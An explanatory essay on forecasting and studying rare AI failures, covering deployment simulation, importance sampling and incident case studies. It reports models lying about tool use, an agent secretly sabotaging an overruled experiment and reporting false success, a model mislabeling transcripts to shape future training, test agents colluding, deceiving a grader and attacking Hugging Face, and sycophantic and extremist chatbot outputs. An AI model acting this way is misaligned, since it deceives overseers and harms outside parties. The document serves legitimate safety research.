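This method counts failures, so it needs no assumption about the shape of the tail. It also makes the test hard for a model to recognise, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests.

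Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including harassment, fabricated facts and lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts used in the main analysis after the model's release but before looking at results from real use; the forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but the largest errors were roughly ten times as large.

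The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the existing tests did so in 7 (54%).

The comparison looks less one-sided in detail. Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. Those prompts had produced no such failures with any of the models, so the prediction was no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

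A simpler rival was harder to beat. Someone could forecast that each kind of misbehaviour would be exactly as common with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate than this no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the statistical test gave no support for the claim that it was better overall (p = 0.66). These are some of the results, as rates per 100,000 replies:

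| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted that the rate of this behavior would fall, but it tripled, and the prediction was 21 times too low. The forecast for fabricating facts was less than half the actual rate, and it worsened the simulation's average score even more. Without the fabrication category, the simulation would have scored better than the no-change forecast.

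Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on larger changes, which matter more. It beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. This is useful evidence that the simulation can detect real changes, but nobody knows before release which categories will change. A developer who sees a forecast of a large increase must decide whether to believe it, and the row for concealing uncertainty shows that such a forecast can be a false alarm.

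The simulation also gave better rate estimates than the difficult prompts did in six of nine categories. The researchers don't treat this as a confirmed result, because they had to correct an error in the estimates from the difficult prompts after seeing the outcomes. The correction reduced the simulation's lead.

### Errors from the setting and errors from the inputs

A simulation can be inaccurate because it runs the new model under unrealistic conditions, or because people send different messages after the release. Williams and colleagues tested for these two problems separately once GPT-5.4 was in use. To test for the first, they had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment again and compared these simulated answers with its real replies. The conversations came from the same source, so any consistent difference had to come from the conditions of the simulation. To test for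 the second, they compared GPT-5.4's simulated answers to conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment with its simulated answers to conversations from its own, so that only the conversations differed.

The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from unrealistic test conditions. If the conditions had been perfectly realistic, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers think the conditions were unrealistic mainly because they ran the model through different software from what real users get, which they have since fixed.

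Tools are harder to reproduce. A coding agent may read files, run commands and use websites that have changed since the original conversation, and letting an untested model use live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. A third model, asked to tell real and simulated sessions apart, initially picked the simulated session as the real one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to online services, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

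OpenAI still uses the method. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst firm's account of the model released in September 2026, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra never tried to get around a safeguard called Auto-Review. If the tasks were independent and each gave Astra an opportunity to try, the rule of three would put an upper bound of about one in 18,000 on the rate of attempts.

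Researchers outside an AI company can't replay its users' conversations, but they can use public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. They had five recent OpenAI models write new replies. Their forecasts of real-world failure rates were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. Williams and colleagues compared WildChat directly with recent private data and found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the private data.

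GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in the WildChat simulation at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the WildChat conversations predated the behaviour. This suggests that the behaviour came from the model and did not depend on a new kind of request. But forecast errors were about 37 times as large for behaviours involving tools and longer tasks as for other behaviours, since WildChat consists mostly of short chats. Sheahan and Carroll also worked on the original study, and they checked the forecasts against OpenAI's private data, so outsiders have yet to confirm the results.

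Counting failures also requires enough conversations for them to appear. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The clinics' error occurs at a fifth of that rate, so it would have about an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 200,000 simulated replies.

The limit is higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of, because the search has to detect them. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would reliably find a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. A search of about 700,000 conversations that found nothing could then rule out only rates above about 0.003%. They would expect about 20 cases at that rate, whereas the limit under the rule of three is the rate at which they would expect three.

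### What does a good forecast explain?

A forecast can be accurate without explaining anything. A forecast that assumed no change predicted almost exactly how often GPT-5.4 would conceal uncertainty, but it does not explain why the model does so in about one reply in 400.

The straight line explains slightly more. A developer can use it to understand why a service that grows a hundredfold will receive much riskier messages than any in its tests. On Woodward's view, explaining a rate means showing what it depends on, and the line shows how the rate depends on the number of queries. But the line summarises the scores of one finished model, so a developer can't use it to work out how cleaning the training text or removing a reward would change the risk.

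Deployment simulation can help determine whether a failure became more common because the model changed or because users asked for different things, since it changes the model while keeping the conversations the same. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies. When GPT-5.4 answered conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, the rate was 198. Changes in what users asked could not have caused the increase from 65 to 198, so the new model is the likely cause. The simulation does not show what in GPT-5.4's training made it lie about tools more often.

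An explanation can also improve a forecast. If the clinics' engineers suspected that needless zeros caused errors, they could send the assistant 3,000 messages containing one and should find about 60 wrong doses, a rate of 2%. They could then count how many real messages contain such a zero, which is one in 20,000, and multiply the two rates to get the true failure rate of one in a million. The rule of three would require a thousand times as many test messages just to show that the rate is no higher than that.

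Without such an explanation, they have to assume that the failures they haven't seen are more extreme versions of the near-failures they have seen. Schwarzer and Niekum say it is still an open question how the shape of a model's failure tail depends on its size, training data and post-training. A developer who changes any of these can't assume the old line still holds, and has to measure the riskiest queries again.

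## How can a failure be studied when there are almost no examples?

The clinics' engineers could easily measure the error rate once they suspected the needless zero, but they first needed a clue that pointed to it. With only one failure in a million answers, it would take far too long to collect enough failures to find something they share that ordinary conversations lack. Making the assistant fail on purpose, for example by instructing it to be careless, is much quicker, but those failures may have little in common with the ones patients would meet.

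### The behaviour posterior

The engineers want a random sample of the failures that the assistant would produce without any provocation. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, call the distribution of such failures the behaviour posterior. If p(y) is the probability of an output y, and S is the set of outputs that show the behaviour, then

p(y | S) = p(y) / p(S) for outputs in S, and 0 for all others,

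where p(S) is the total probability of the behaviour. Suppose a model can give a wrong dose in three ways, with probabilities of 8, 1 and 1 in a million. Then p(S) is 10 in a million, and the posterior gives the three ways probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. An "output" can also include the user's message, in which case samples from the posterior show which messages lead to failures.

With such samples, an investigator can measure which features are statistically relevant in Salmon's sense. For any feature C,

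P(C | failure) / P(C) = P(failure | C) / P(failure).

If a feature is ten times as common among failures as among all uses, uses with that feature are ten times as likely to fail as the average use. This holds only if the failures studied are representative of all failures.

Suppose the engineers haven't noticed the needless zero. They instruct the assistant to answer carelessly, after which 10% of its answers contain a tenfold error, whatever the message. They collect 1,000 of these errors and compare them with ordinary answers:

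| | All ordinary answers | Genuine errors | Provoked errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message has a needless zero | 0.005% | Nearly 100% | 0.005% |
| Reply is one hurried sentence | 20% | 20% | 90% |

Hurried replies are 4.5 times as common among the provoked errors as among ordinary answers, so the engineers might blame short replies and tell the assistant to write longer ones. They would probably not see a needless zero, just as they probably wouldn't in an ordinary test of 1,000 messages. Among genuine errors, hurried replies are no more common than usual, but the zero is about 20,000 times as common. The error rate for messages with the zero is therefore about 20,000 times the base rate of one in a million, or 2%.

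User-reported failures can mislead in a similar way, because people notice some errors more than others. A parent is more likely to question a dose of 50 ml than one of 0.5 ml.

### Importance sampling

Statisticians can correct for a biased sample if they know how biased it is. In importance sampling, a developer draws n answers from an altered version of the model that fails often, and gives each failure a weight. If p(y) is the original model's probability for an answer and q(y) is the altered version's, the estimate is

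p(S) ≈ (1/n) × the sum of p(y)/q(y) over the failures in the sample.

For example, the original model might give a certain wrong answer with a probability of 2 in 100,000, and the altered version might give it 20% of the time. Each instance of that answer then has a weight of 0.0001. Among 1,000 answers from the altered version, about 200 will be that answer, and their weights add up to 0.02. Dividing by 1,000 gives 2 in 100,000, the original model's probability. With ordinary sampling, the developer would need about 50,000 answers to see the error once.

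The method can give very inaccurate estimates if the altered version rarely produces some kinds of failure. Suppose the original model writes the wrong dose in figures once in 100,000 answers and in words equally often. The altered version writes it in figures 20% of the time but in words only once in a million answers. A sample of 1,000 answers will almost always contain no errors in words, and the estimate will be half the true rate. About once in a thousand samples, an error in words will appear with a weight of 10, and the estimate will be about 1%, which is 500 times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average, but nearly every one is too low, and the developer can't tell this from the sample.

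The ideal altered version would draw its answers from the behaviour posterior. Every answer would then be a failure with a weight of exactly p(S), so a single answer would give the probability without error. Developers usually can't build this version, but the closer they get to it, the better the estimate and the examples will be.

### Two recent estimators

Angell and colleagues made harmful answers more common by steering open models. They added the average difference between unsafe and safe examples to a model's internal activity, much as Xiao and Aranguri did with their probing vector. Strong steering can produce text that the original model would almost never write. To limit this, they mixed the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, and had the original model finish answers that the steered one had started. They chose the settings that brought the result closest to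 the behaviour posterior.

Researchers tested 313 harmful requests on five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling gave estimates similar to those from this brute-force method, using a tenth to a twentieth as many answers.

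That comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion, and 10,000 ordinary answers would almost certainly include no harmful ones even if the true probability were a thousand times higher. An AI judge also labeled answers as harmful or harmless, and a judge's mistakes matter more as failures become rarer. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a true failure rate of one in a million will look like about one in 10,000. Outsiders can't use the method on most commercial models because steering requires access to the weights.

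In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sampled all text from the original model and changed only which unfinished answers it continued. The model started many answers to one prompt, all with equal weight. At intervals, the researchers used the model's internal activity to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seemed to end in failure. They then gave each group about the same number of continuations and adjusted the weights so that each group's total weight did not change.

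Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look risky. The developer continues 500 copies drawn from those ten and 500 from the other 990. The risky answers made up 1% of the original total weight, so each of their 500 copies has a weight of 0.01 / 500, or 0.00002. If five of these copies end in failure and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.00002, or one in 10,000.

Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the developer forms the groups, although poor groups make it less precise. The developer can also reuse the same answers if the definition of a failure changes. But the five failures may all share the same beginning, so they may be less varied than five independent ones.

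The method also helps little when an answer shows no early sign of going wrong. The clinics' assistant has the same chance of writing "5" after "The dose is" in every run of the mother's message, and only the random draw of the next token determines whether the answer is right. In this case the engineers could read the 2% directly from the model's token probabilities.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes a related technique called adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one case in ten reaches the first level of severity, and one in ten at each level reaches the next, one in a million reaches the sixth. This requires a score that rises gradually towards the failure. Developers may have such a score for toxic language, but they may not have one for an all-or-nothing failure, such as an agent deleting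 a directory.

### Estimates that need no example

All these methods have to produce some failures or near-failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe from a model's internal workings, without finding any input that causes one. One motivation is that a model might deliberately behave well whenever it suspects a test, so a search for bad inputs might find none.

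In one of their examples, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active on one input in 100 and they are independent, the probability of all 20 together is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by testing inputs. This result depends on the independence assumption, since the probability would be one in 100 if the 20 features always appeared together. The researchers acknowledged that their methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments.

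Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a random input would make a model choose a particular token next. They used three very small models, with one, two and four layers. For each kind of input, they ran about 4.3 billion examples through each model to find the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs.

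The importance-sampling methods favoured inputs that made the chosen token more likely, then corrected for the bias. Activation extrapolation instead used the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. One version split each recording of this activity into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned about 65,000 recordings into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the token's estimated probability was the share of these that would produce it.

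Importance sampling was generally more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling is likely to fail when nobody can find an input that causes the behaviour. A developer could use an extrapolated estimate to decide whether to release a model. But the estimate would provide no failures to examine, so the developer would still not know what the failures had in common.

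### How realistic are provoked failures?

Xun and colleagues tested how closely provoked failures match genuine ones. They drew 50 million answers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, to each of 20 prompts from real users. They automatically labelled these billion answers for seven behaviours, including swearing, mentioning goblins and using a Chinese character. They then chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with probabilities from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. Even the rarest of these had hundreds of genuine examples, so the researchers knew what provoked examples should look like.

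Each method had to produce an altered version of the model that showed the behaviour in at least 10% of its answers. The researchers then measured two qualities:

- **Coverage:** how much less likely the altered version is to produce the genuine examples than the behaviour posterior is.
- **Realism:** how much more likely the altered version's own examples are under that version than under the posterior.

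Both scores are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which average the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. A score of 0 means a perfect match, and each additional 2.3 points means the typical ratio is ten times larger. A version that wrote every wrong dose in figures might score fairly well for realism but badly for coverage if many real errors were written in words.

When a user asks what "get sandbagged" means, the original model uses a particular swear word in about one answer in 18,000. One genuine example was an ordinary definition apart from the swear word. When the researchers used a system prompt chosen from many candidates to provoke swearing, the model instead insulted the user. Steering produced gibberish containing the swear word. An investigator who saw only these provoked answers might conclude that the model swears when it is hostile or has broken down. The system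 prompt scored about 25 for both coverage and realism, which corresponds to a factor of tens of billions. A version of the model fine-tuned on genuine examples scored 3.1 for coverage and 4.3 for realism, or factors of about 20 and 70, and one of its answers looked much like the genuine one.

Across the 21 tasks, system prompts and steering needed relatively few model calls but improved little after about 100,000. Fine-tuning on genuine examples of the behaviour kept improving, but it took about a million calls to match the other two methods. It needs so many calls because the examples are hard to find. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 answers, a million answers contain only about ten examples.

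The researchers also tried several training methods from earlier work, but none was more efficient than this simple fine-tuning. One of these methods was based on *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which uses the expected final outcome to guide an answer while the model is still writing it.

Unrealistic examples also led to poor estimates of how common a behaviour was. The best system-prompt methods were typically wrong by a factor of 20 to 90, and fine-tuning with the largest budget by a factor of about four. Versions that needed more samples than the researchers drew mostly gave underestimates, as in the example of doses in figures and words.

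Whether steering worked depended more on the behaviour than on how rare it was. It always pushed swearing past the 10% threshold but never did so for goblins, so Angell and colleagues' good results with steering may not carry over to every kind of failure. Their idea of mixing the altered model with the original was more dependable, and improved coverage and realism for every method that Xun and colleagues combined with it.

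The benchmark is deliberately easy. Answers have at most 50 tokens, each task has a fixed prompt, and a simple text search can detect the behaviour. Prompts and steering also scored poorly on models with 27 and 31 billion weights. Every method did worse on two behaviours that required an AI judge, one of which was falsely claiming to have a physical body. A method might still work well for a particular behaviour, but a developer would need genuine examples to confirm it.

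### Searching for failures in simulated workplaces

Researchers who study AI agents often don't know at first how common a failure is, or even whether it exists. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a report on Anthropic's research blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for serious failures in fictional workplaces. They wrote scenarios in which an agent might do harm, used another AI system to play the people and tools around the agent, read the transcripts, and revised the scenarios. When a scenario produced a striking failure, they ran it 20 times on each of about a dozen models.

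In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at an AI company and objected to an experiment that would remove some of a model's capacity for introspection. After the project leader overruled it, the agent overwrote one of the experiment's required files with zeros, so that the run would finish normally but have no effect. It then reported success, and admitted the change only when the project leader asked detailed questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another eight. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs, although most interfered openly in some.

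These cases show that a current model can behave this way and that the behaviour in this scenario was not a single accident. Researchers can also change one detail of a scenario to test what causes a failure. Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether the AI had complied. When the prompt stated that "non-compliant" transcripts would be used to discourage such behaviour in future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the false label "compliant" in 74% of its answers. When the prompt stated that "compliant" transcripts would be used for this purpose instead, it gave the false label in 3%. The transcripts were the same, so the stated use of the label must have caused most of the false answers.

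But 11 out of 20, like the blackmail rates, is closer to an elicitation probability than to a base rate. Importance sampling can't turn it into a base rate, because the researchers don't know how likely the scenario is in real use or how likely their search was to produce it.

A low count is also weak evidence of safety. After no failures in 20 runs, the 95% interval that Lynch and colleagues used still extends to a failure rate of about 16%. They also warn against using the results to rank models, because they developed the sabotage scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a different version might have led the models that never interfered secretly to do so.

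The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned this possibility in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly interfered in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show an effect. In earlier work that Lynch and colleagues cite, suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. A simulation could therefore make a failure look more or less common than it would be in real use.

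These cases are also similar partly because of choices the researchers made. In several, an agent believes that something is morally wrong, tells its superiors and is overruled. This may be what usually leads to sabotage, or just what the researchers expected to lead to it. A company could check by searching its own records for agents that changed a file and then reported a normal run, whether or not they had objected to anything. Any cases it found would be real failures, and it could compare them with ordinary runs to see whether objections were more common before the failures.

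## When does the explanation lie outside training?

The clinics' assistant lost decimal points because of its training, but patients could have received the same wrong answers from a model without that fault. Suppose a software update had removed the decimal point from some messages before they reached the model. The mother's "5.0ml" would have arrived as "50ml", and the model would have repeated it correctly. The engineers would not find the cause in the training data. They would learn more by testing another model behind the same software, which would also answer 50 ml, and by testing this model without the update, which would answer correctly.

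Since 2025, companies and a government institute have published their own explanations of several serious failures. The organizations attribute these failures to training, the instructions a model received, the software and settings around it, the environment it worked in, and the people who should have noticed the problem earlier. Most of the explanations include several of these causes.

### Two failures in public use

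On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later it gave a longer explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

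The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, so the fault may have come from the combination. OpenAI could have tested this by retraining the model with one change left out at a time, but it did not report doing so.

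The withdrawal shows only that something in the update probably caused the behaviour, since the users and the product stayed the same while the model changed. But OpenAI had reduced much of the harm the night before the withdrawal by changing the system prompt. A new instruction can therefore suppress a fault that came from training, so fixing a failure by changing the instructions doesn't show that the old instructions caused it.

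Training explains why the model flattered people, but not why OpenAI released it. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the other tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it mainly because of those users. Their approval was a poor check on a model that had learned from users' approval, since people who enjoy flattery would reward it both in training and in the trial.

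OpenAI did not say what share of answers were sycophantic, and its explanation does not mention any outside review. The failure was probably not rare, because the update changed the model's manner in ordinary conversations.

The second case involves Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers users on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update late on 7 July to the code that prepares Grok's input brought back a set of old instructions, which changed how the bot interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours.

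Grok's instructions included a statement that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. xAI said that the update had made Grok susceptible to extremist views in some users' posts, and that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

The timing supports this explanation if the offensive posts started with the update and stopped when xAI removed it. But xAI had released another update three days earlier, on 4 July. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, a task force asked the company whether its tests before that release had given any warning. It asked the same about an update of 14 May, after which Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial. xAI had blamed the May episode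 on an unauthorised modification and promised measures to stop anyone changing Grok's prompts without review. In July a code update changed the instructions, and a review of prompt edits might not have covered it.

The explanation rests on xAI's own statement. The company published Grok's new system prompt, but outsiders can't test how that version of the model responded to the old instructions. They also can't calculate the failure rate from the 16 hours alone, because they would need to know how many posts Grok wrote in that time and how many were offensive.

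### Two failures during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that AI agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real organisations. To measure the models' full abilities, both had switched off safeguards that protect the public versions. The failure rates from these tests therefore can't be applied to ordinary use.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI blamed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents that drew models away from their goal.

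The evidence about impossible tasks is fairly strong. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. The two factors are hard to separate, because an agent that solves its task can stop, while one with an impossible task keeps going until its budget runs out. Comparing agents on both kinds of task after the same amount of work would help separate them.

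OpenAI also found a cause in training. Some training tasks had not worked as intended, and models had sometimes earned rewards by going outside the tools they were meant to use. The company reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that this behaviour had become more common during one of the main model's training runs. As with the goblins, only a second run without those rewards would show how much of the rise they caused.

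OpenAI staff had several chances to intervene. On 27 June an alert led them to a test in which agents were already using a message board, but those on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. A second alert on 5 July revealed a more serious breach. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the attack. The leaders responsible for incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

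Three outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, checked part of this explanation during six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They agreed that impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat, but also found that the agents had misunderstood the test. The agents already had a way to produce the expected answers, but believed that a grader would read their records and reject answers obtained improperly. They spent much of their effort trying to deceive this grader, although OpenAI had no such check.

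The two reports differ slightly on what the agents were looking for on Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find the solutions, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. About 60 seemed to focus most on the scoring, and about 30 on the solutions or records. The researchers had to rely on AI agents for this analysis and had no time to check the classifications in detail. The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack.

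The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and the researchers couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Their work therefore provides independent evidence about the tasks and the message board, but not about the rewards. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

The rate is only roughly known. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and the 1,200 on the message board would be 6% of 20,000 or 1.5% of 80,000. The agents' decisions were far from independent. Of 533 agents that were active on the board around the start of the attack, over 90% soon took part. An agent's chance of attacking Hugging Face was therefore low when it started its task but very high once it had joined the others on the board. This makes the attack closer to one failure than to 700 for the purpose of estimating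 how often such attacks will happen.

AISI's case is unusual because the institute published the number of runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and to deceive the person reviewing it, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Its figures for each model give these rates:

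| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall rate is 10 in 122, not 19 in 122, because one run could include several actions. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a difference as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only about one time in 50. But most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and materials it had left online. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may have gone wrong only because an earlier run did.

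According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors. The institute had given the agents internet access without telling them what they must not do there, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so this mistake can't explain every case. Comparing the share of runs that went wrong with and without the mistake would measure its effect.

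AISI investigated its own test and said it intended to work with METR on an independent review. It also said it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour would be in other conditions, or when the agents understood they were acting in the real world.

### How the causes compare

The four explanations fit together like this:

| Kind of cause | GPT-4o | Grok | Hugging Face | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
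| Training | New reward from user feedback | Ruled out by xAI | Rewards for going outside the intended tools | Persistent models, but origin not traced |
| Instructions | – | Old instructions restored | Simpler prompts than in public products | No stated limits on internet use, mistakes in some prompts |
| Software and settings | Stored memories of users, in some cases | Faulty code update | Safeguards off, security flaws | Safeguards off, internet on |
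| Environment | – | Extremist posts from users | Impossible tasks, other agents | Very hard task, materials left by other agents |
| Oversight | Testers' doubts overruled | Testing questioned by task force | Tests continued after alerts | No live monitoring |

Inadequate oversight is the easiest cause to find after a failure, because every harmful failure got past whoever was responsible for preventing it. The alerts at OpenAI look important in hindsight, but we can't judge the staff's decision without knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Still, OpenAI could have prevented the attack by keeping its tests closed after 5 July, regardless of why the agents behaved as they did.

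The table also doesn't show how much each cause contributed. A company can truthfully name five causes without saying whether the failure would still have happened if one of them had been absent, and the company usually decides which causes to investigate.

### Measuring the share owed to training

The two comparisons from the clinics' example can provide such weights. Let p(M, C) be the probability that model M fails in circumstances C, where M and C are the model and circumstances of the actual failure. Let M′ be another model and C′ other circumstances. Then

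share avoided by changing the model = 1 − p(M′, C) / p(M, C),

share avoided by changing the circumstances = 1 − p(M, C′) / p(M, C).

In AISI's test, p(M, C) was 21% for Mythos 5 and p(M′, C) was 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent and both models faced the same conditions, using GPT-5.6 Sol throughout would have avoided about 86% of the failures with Mythos 5. Estimating the second share requires running Mythos 5 with, for example, a clear list of forbidden actions.

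The two shares needn't add up to 100%. The clinics could avoid nearly all the errors on messages with a needless zero either by using a model without the fault or by changing "5.0" to "5" before the model receives the message. Both shares are close to 100% because each error requires both the fault and the zero. The errors therefore can't be divided into a percentage due to training and a percentage due to the message.

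The blackmail experiments of 2025 were nearly a complete version of this test. Models behaved very differently from one another in the same scenario, and none misbehaved in the control version, so both the model and the circumstances mattered.

The first comparison can wrongly suggest that training isn't the cause. If every model fails in the same circumstances, the circumstances may be responsible, but the models may also share a fault because they all learned from similar text. This is Rose's problem again, since comparing people who have all had the same exposure can't reveal its effect. To tell these explanations apart, a developer would need a model with substantially different training, and may not be able to find one.

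xAI answered only the second question for Grok, claiming in effect that the same model would not have posted such remarks without the old instructions. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that the cause was independent of the language model, because an instruction's effect depends on what the model has learned to do with it. Dubiński and colleagues' models called themselves Hitler almost every time they were told to adopt an unexpected character, but only because their training had linked that instruction to Hitler. Another model might have responded to xAI's instructions by being rude about politicians instead.

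Researchers could test this by giving the old instructions and the same users' posts to several other chatbots. If the others also praised Hitler, the instructions would explain most of the failure. If only Grok did, its training would have contributed too, and deleting the instructions would leave that tendency in place. The public evidence includes neither this comparison nor Grok's failure rates with and without the instructions.

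After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI created a test of how often models attack systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the software and system prompt of OpenAI's public products. By the formula above, changing these circumstances could avoid over 99% of such failures.

OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. The company also doesn't say which models it used in the new experiments. It had stopped all use of the model that was mainly responsible by 25 July, within a week of discovering the incident, so the hundredfold reduction may not apply to that model.

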